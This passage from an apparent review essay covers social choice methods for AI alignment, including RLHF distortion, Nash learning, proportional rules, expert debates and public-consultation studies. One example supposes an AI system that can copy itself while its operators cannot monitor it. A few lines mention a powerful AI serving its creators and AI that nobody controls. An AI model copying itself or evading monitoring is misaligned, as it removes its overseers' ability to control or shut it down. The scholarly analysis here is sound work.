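*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how much linear scores must be corrected to respect unanimous and majority preferences. Suppose three outputs have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can rank them in that order or the reverse, but it can never rank the middle one first. The paper therefore allows a correction to each output's score, called slack, and computes the smallest total slack that satisfies the requirements. If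 preferred outputs must score at least η higher than the alternatives, the total for *m* outputs is at most about η*m*²/4, and in some cases it is at least half that.

Nobody can look up a correction for an output the model has not yet written, so Nasipuri and colleagues also designed a method to make the linear part reverse as few pairs as possible. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements. With 500 groups at a time, the usual linear reward model reversed 17.5% of the majority and unanimous preferences it was supposed to respect, and the new method reversed 1.4%. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2% and 0.4%. The failure therefore occurs with real preferences, though not often. The researchers measured these percentages on the same preferences they used to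 fit the models, so the advantage may be smaller on new outputs.

### How much average utility training can lose

A rule can violate some of these conditions and still serve people well on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly it can serve them. They use distortion, the worst-case ratio that Fickinger and colleagues calculated for their voting procedure, but with average utility instead of total utility.

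In the model, each person values every output between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β describes how sharply choices follow these values. Someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99% of the time if β is 5. As β rises, it becomes harder to tell mild preferences from strong ones, because people choose almost as consistently in both cases.

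Suppose β is 5. A fifth of people value output X at 1 and every other output at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and every other output at 0.1. X is worth 0.2 on average, and each other output is worth 0.08. Yet X wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always choose it and the majority choose against it only 62% of the time. The other outputs also tie with one another. With many outputs and one comparison per person, no method can identify X much better than by guessing.

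Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β) if each person makes one comparison. This bound is about 2.5 when β is 5, and close to β/2 for large β. If there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF has a distortion of at most the square of that bound, or about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable minimum.

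In practice, developers keep the model close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training, which makes the guarantee for RLHF much worse. In the 60/40 example, B has the highest score because of its record against C. If the reference model almost never produces C, only A and B matter in practice, and B still has the higher score although most people prefer A. Gölz and colleagues construct a more extreme case in which nearly all comparisons involve an output that the reference model hardly ever produces. A tiny minority's enthusiasm gives one of the remaining outputs the higher score, although the other is far better on average. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with β, and is unbounded if developers may correlate their choices of the two outputs in each pair.

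These are worst cases, and no experiment here shows that a deployed chatbot loses this much. The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the outputs people compare and those the reference model generates. A developer could try to make the two match, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how high the distortion can be in that case.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback aims to produce a model whose outputs people would prefer to those of any rival model at least half the time. It does not require a separate score for each output. Developers can approach this goal by training the model against versions of itself.

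For a single question, the ideal result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible output. One lottery's margin over another is the share of people who prefer its output minus the share who prefer the other's, averaged over many random draws from both. A lottery is maximal if its margin over every other lottery is at least zero.

In the 60/40 example, the maximal lottery always picks A, because a majority prefers A to every other option. It would still pick A if C did not exist. For the three stakeholders whose majority votes formed a cycle, it gives each policy a probability of one third, so nobody can gain by setting the order of the votes.

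Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, about β/2 for large β. This holds whichever outputs people compare and however close the model must stay to the reference model. But Nash learning treats minorities poorly. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the maximal lottery always gives the majority's answer, and a small change in opinion would make it always give the other. Exact copies of an output do not affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates still can.

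### Strength of preference

Suppose half the people choose one output and half choose another. Everyone may be indifferent and choosing at random, or two camps may each strongly dislike the other's favourite. If each person makes only one comparison, the data are the same in both cases. The difference matters to a developer who cares about how benefits are shared as well as the average. An output worth 2 to everyone has the same average as an output worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but many would think the first better.

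Small changes to the questions could help a great deal. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify which kinds of preference exist and how common each is, if the preferences have a fairly simple structure. Asking people to choose the best of three outputs can also reveal much more than asking them to compare two. The time someone takes to answer gives some information about how strongly they feel. Much of the loss therefore comes from how developers collect feedback, which they could change without settling any dispute about voting rules.

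### Proportional shares and manipulation

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) proposes giving each output a probability that reflects how many people rank it first. The simplest such rule is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their choice. In the 60/40 example, it would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%. Nobody gains by misreporting, since a person's answer matters only if the rule picks that person.

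Pairwise data don't generally show how many people rank each output first, but they set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can rank B first. Kim and colleagues take each output's worst win rate as its limit and make the probabilities proportional to these limits. The worst win rates in the example are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the method gives the same probabilities as random dictatorship. The match is less exact in general. With 20 outputs, no method based on pairwise data can guarantee every group more than a tenth of its proportional share.

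The Borda rule is easy to manipulate in this example. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Under the proportional method, a group with a share *w* of the population cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2. This bound is loose, since it would let a group of 40% reach 70%. A sharper version limits B's supporters to the 40% they already have.

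No rule can guarantee every group some share and also always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter that shifts their method gradually from one aim to the other. They tested it with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 comparisons in each of 50 runs. People preferred RLHF's choice to a random film 78% of the time and Nash learning's choice 77% of the time, but both methods gave some groups' favourites no chance of being chosen. With the most proportional setting, people preferred the chosen film to a random one 60% of the time, but every group received at least 49% of its proportional share. When one group misreported its preferences strategically, its favourite's probability of being chosen rose on average by 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning and less than 0.001 under a nearly proportional setting.

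The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 1,000 simulated people's preferences among ten colours. Even at the most proportional setting, the worst-served group got 9% of its share. A standard method that trains directly on comparisons gave that group almost nothing. However, the model trained that way won 86% of comparisons with the original model, while the one trained with the proportional method won 62%. The differences were smaller in two further tests that used another AI model's judgments in place of people's.

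Some of RLHF's vulnerability may come from the final stage of training, which turns a small lead in score into a near-certain win. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that instead chooses between two options with the probabilities implied by the fitted scores. If people's utilities are linear in the features and the model faces the same questions in use as in training, the model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as letting a randomly chosen person decide each time. When people's choices are perfectly consistent, nobody can gain by misreporting.

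Resistance to manipulation does not guarantee good results. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship has unlimited distortion, because it can follow a large majority's weak preference against a minority's very strong one. They found no case that extreme in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and chatbot answers. But in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, RLHF, random dictatorship and even the rule that maximizes average welfare each left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Setting a minimum level of welfare for each person could prevent this, but it requires knowing who gave which answers. Higher minimums also reduced average welfare, mainly because of what was needed to protect a small number of people.

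## Objections to relying on social choice

Better methods of combining preferences will do little for existential safety unless poor methods cause much of the danger. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, raised this doubt in comments on Critch's 2020 post. He agreed that many important problems would remain even if people could align AI with its users, but he thought existing institutions offered obvious ways to approach them. He asked what failures technical research could prevent. In his view, a firm or government could align AI with its aims using the same techniques as an individual, and AI systems that each represented one person could deal with one another in markets and democracies.

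Christiano took a similar view of Critch's fear that society will become too complex to follow. He thought AI systems that represented people's interests well could help them understand society and change it, and that building such systems is a single/single problem. He considered preparing institutions for AI one of the most important things anyone could do, but he doubted that it would look much like AI research or that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

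Critch replied that giving everyone more power to pursue their own aims does not automatically make society healthier, and might only hasten something destructive. He wanted AI systems to fit into society, meaning that people other than the user can see what a system is doing and can tell that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what each system was doing. A well-aligned system might adopt such features on its own because they would benefit its user, but Critch preferred to build them in from the start. His reply is a good argument for transparency. It supports social choice less directly, because fairness requires some standard that many people accept.

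Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what companies do with safer technology, such as research that makes AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch's view was roughly that a company releases a system once its reliability reaches a set level, say 7 out of 10, so better research brings the release forward but the released system still scores 7. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10, research that raises reliability from 5 to 7 lets it release a system with a speed of 3 instead of 5, and the public gets a slower but more reliable product.

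A 2026 decision by OpenAI partly fits Critch's view. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (September 2026) reported that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. Better alignment techniques would presumably have let OpenAI release it sooner. But in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) also wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. If companies raise their requirements over time, better techniques can improve the systems they release as well as let them release sooner.

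In 2024 Critch argued more broadly that no technical advance in AI is safe regardless of who uses it. People can ask an obedient AI system to help build a dangerous one, and tools for understanding models help developers build the next model faster. He wanted researchers to consider who would receive their ideas and what those people would do with them. The warning also applies to computational social choice, since a company could use a public vote to legitimize a decision it had already made. One commenter answered that work on obedience can still help on average. That depends on whether AI that nobody controls is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people.

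Much of the dispute depends on such estimates. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized Critch's post for a newsletter, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't try to do what people want at about 10%, if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He thought the risk was no higher because companies already have strong incentives to avoid such failures, and Critch rated some alignment research low for the same reason. Critch thought existential failure was most likely to come from something other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Shah was much more optimistic that ordinary governance would handle those other risks, so he ranked alignment higher. Neither of them derived his estimate from data.

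### Who can use powerful AI

How much people need new methods of collective decision-making also depends on how many of them have powerful AI. In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, described three cases. A single system with nearly all the power would have to be democratic by design or have very robust controls on who could use it. If there were several powerful systems, they would mainly need to cooperate well. If everyone had a personal system, companies and governments could still use their greater wealth to gain power through AI, and she thought only regulation could stop them.

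Christiano did not think a democratic AI system was a likely route to a good outcome. Even if a state controlled powerful AI, he thought it unlikely, and probably undesirable, that an aggregation procedure run by the AI would replace the state.

Critch had predicted that companies would sell aligned AI widely, and by late 2026 they were selling very capable systems to the public. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can send email and make purchases through the user's accounts. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model anyone could download was only about three months behind the best models on public sale.

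Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers by a model it had not released, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026). Governments restrict access too, which Critch's list of commercial and social pressures leaves out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

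Access is therefore wide but delayed and conditional. A delay of a few months may matter little for writing email, but it could matter a great deal if the newest systems gave their owners a decisive advantage. Critch's "alignment revolution" has only partly begun, because developers still struggle to align the systems they sell. Restricted access also adds urgency to the older problem of how a few owners should share one powerful system.

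### Whether to aggregate preferences at all

Some critics accept that many people should have a say in how AI behaves, but do not think adding up their preferences is the right way to do this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences come from people's values and reasons, so they are evidence of what people care about and should not be the target of alignment.

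Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers don't show what they would think is right once they considered the law and the writers, who may not be among those asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgments about harm, a developer might ask the people most likely to suffer it, or follow whoever objects most strongly, because a majority may not notice some kinds of discrimination. A social choice theorist could accept all this, since a veto is part of an aggregation rule.

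Changing preferences are harder to deal with. People adapt to poverty or oppression by wanting less, and an AI system that tries to satisfy people's preferences may be able to change them more easily than meet them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that standard training fixes preferences when the data is collected, while users and the world keep changing. Developers can collect new data, but they still have to decide whether a change in people's preferences was for the better.

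Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could or would build an AI system to maximize humanity's combined preferences. Harsanyi's weighted sum requires somebody to decide how much a gain for Alice counts against a loss for Bob. Even with those weights settled, planning for everyone would take an enormous amount of computation. Developers have investors and governments to satisfy, so they have little incentive to build an impartial planner, and a system with that much power might well serve its creators instead.

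They propose that people negotiate standards for each use of AI instead. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for instance, and personal assistants would serve their users without harming others. People with different values can often agree on such rules without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. Where they can't agree on rules, each can run their own system if it has little effect on others, or designers can follow the rules people would have agreed to in a negotiation.

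This works less well for very powerful AI. Building separate systems doesn't help when each one endangers everybody, and somebody has to predict what people would have agreed to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is most dangerous in such cases, though they hope that people would at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also expect a full theory of negotiated standards to draw on social choice, bargaining theory and game theory. Their objection is therefore much stronger against maximizing a sum of preferences than against the broad field that Critch recommended.

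### The choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum thinks designers often turn to social choice for reasons it cannot satisfy. Some do not want to impose their own ethics on others, and some would rather not think about ethics at all. But they still face ethical choices, such as how to find out what people value. An AI system might learn people's values by observing their behaviour, or it might try to work out what they would want if they were as intelligent as the system, as in a 2004 proposal called coherent extrapolated volition. The two methods could give very different results for the same people.

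Other designers hope that a crowd will choose more wisely than a few engineers. Baum replies that they need a standard of wisdom to judge whether it does. If they take the standard from the crowd, the argument is circular, and if they supply it themselves, they are imposing their own ethics. He concludes that these difficulties strengthen the case for choosing an ethical view directly. The difficulties don't settle the matter, because a designer who chooses directly must still decide, for example, whether animals or future generations count.

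People can also change the result by changing the population. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines an AI system that follows the combined values of everyone alive. Someone could make it adopt their own values by killing everyone who disagreed. Even a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences would not prevent this. A ban on all influence would be too broad, since teachers also change people's values. Designers need a way to tell acceptable from unacceptable influence, and Baum points out that they cannot derive it from the values that the influence has altered.

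Other critics ask whether AI companies can justify their choices to the people affected. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that telling an AI system to be helpful, honest and harmless gives it too little guidance when several parties have claims on it. They think the right principles are the ones a fair process produces. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail where reasonable people disagree about morality. They say none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right, or enough political legitimacy for an AI system to give it.

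Researchers in social choice can reply that their field has always dealt with more than preferences. Its methods can also combine judgments about what is true or right, or votes on the principles a system should follow. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes a training technique from the procedure for deciding what goes into it. Either moral experts or the affected public could write a model's constitution or provide the data for RLHF.

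Combining judgments can also produce paradoxes, however. Suppose three stakeholders agree to shut down an AI system if, and only if, it can copy itself and its operators cannot monitor it. Alice believes both conditions hold and votes to shut it down. Bob believes only that it can copy itself, and Carol believes only that its operators cannot monitor it, so they both vote to keep it running. Each condition has majority support, but a majority also votes against the shutdown. The group must overrule a majority either on one of the facts or on what to do. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method meeting a few modest conditions can avoid every such inconsistency, a result similar to Arrow's for preferences.

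### What AI companies have asked the public

Anthropic took part in an early attempt to let the public write principles for a language model, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion and removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive ones, leaving 275.

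Software then divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. If one group is twice as large as the other, a statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with has 80% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group.

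*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement needs far more than a bare majority to pass, but the scoring protects only the groups that the software finds. If a tenth of each of two groups strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the score would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement would pass.

Huang and colleagues trained two models in the same way, one on the public's principles and the other on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did equally well in mathematics and language. But it matched the political opinions of every American group less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it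 more often refused to give an opinion. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, which doesn't answer political questions as they would.

The experiment was a weak test of an aggregation rule. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart, so most sensible rules would have picked similar principles. The researchers left the model to resolve the harder problem of conflicts between popular principles. They had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

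OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom lived in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

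Researchers and an automated process turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI had some good reasons for caution. For example, someone judging a single political message isn't prompted to consider what would happen if a chatbot wrote millions of them. But the company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it was less willing to change the parts of the Model Spec that take priority over the rest. It acknowledged that such an automated process may not confer enough legitimacy.

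The companies kept the final say in both cases. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study supplied principles for an experimental model, but the process did not require Anthropic to use them in its products. Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems based on social choice were still uncommon and mainly for research.

### From chatbot answers to control of AI

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves, which sounds close to Critch's goal. But the participants only gave their views on how a chatbot should answer. They had no say over whether the company should train a more powerful model, who should have access to it, or when to shut it down.

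Research on chatbot feedback does not easily apply to those decisions. People who rate answers can't do much if they dislike the result, whereas a state or company that shares control of a powerful system can threaten to leave, build a rival system or use its shutdown key. Critch and Krueger's proposals concern stakeholders of this second kind. Even a voting rule that reflected opinion perfectly would be of little use to them if the losers did not accept its results.

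The public exercises may still help in the way Critch described, by showing that a demand is feasible. A company will find it harder to claim that it cannot consult the public after two of its competitors have done so. But the exercises are weak evidence that governments or the public will insist on consultation, because the companies ran them voluntarily and on their own terms. The White House has so far asked for accountability measures instead. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Critch had rated accountability slightly more helpful than social choice.

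Political pressure can also produce bad rules. Another commenter on Critch's 2020 post warned that established companies often shape regulation to keep out competitors, and that voters may support rules on subjects they know little about. Critch agreed that researchers should help only with legitimate demands. Researchers would then have to judge which demands are legitimate, and Baum says no aggregation rule can make that kind of judgment for them.
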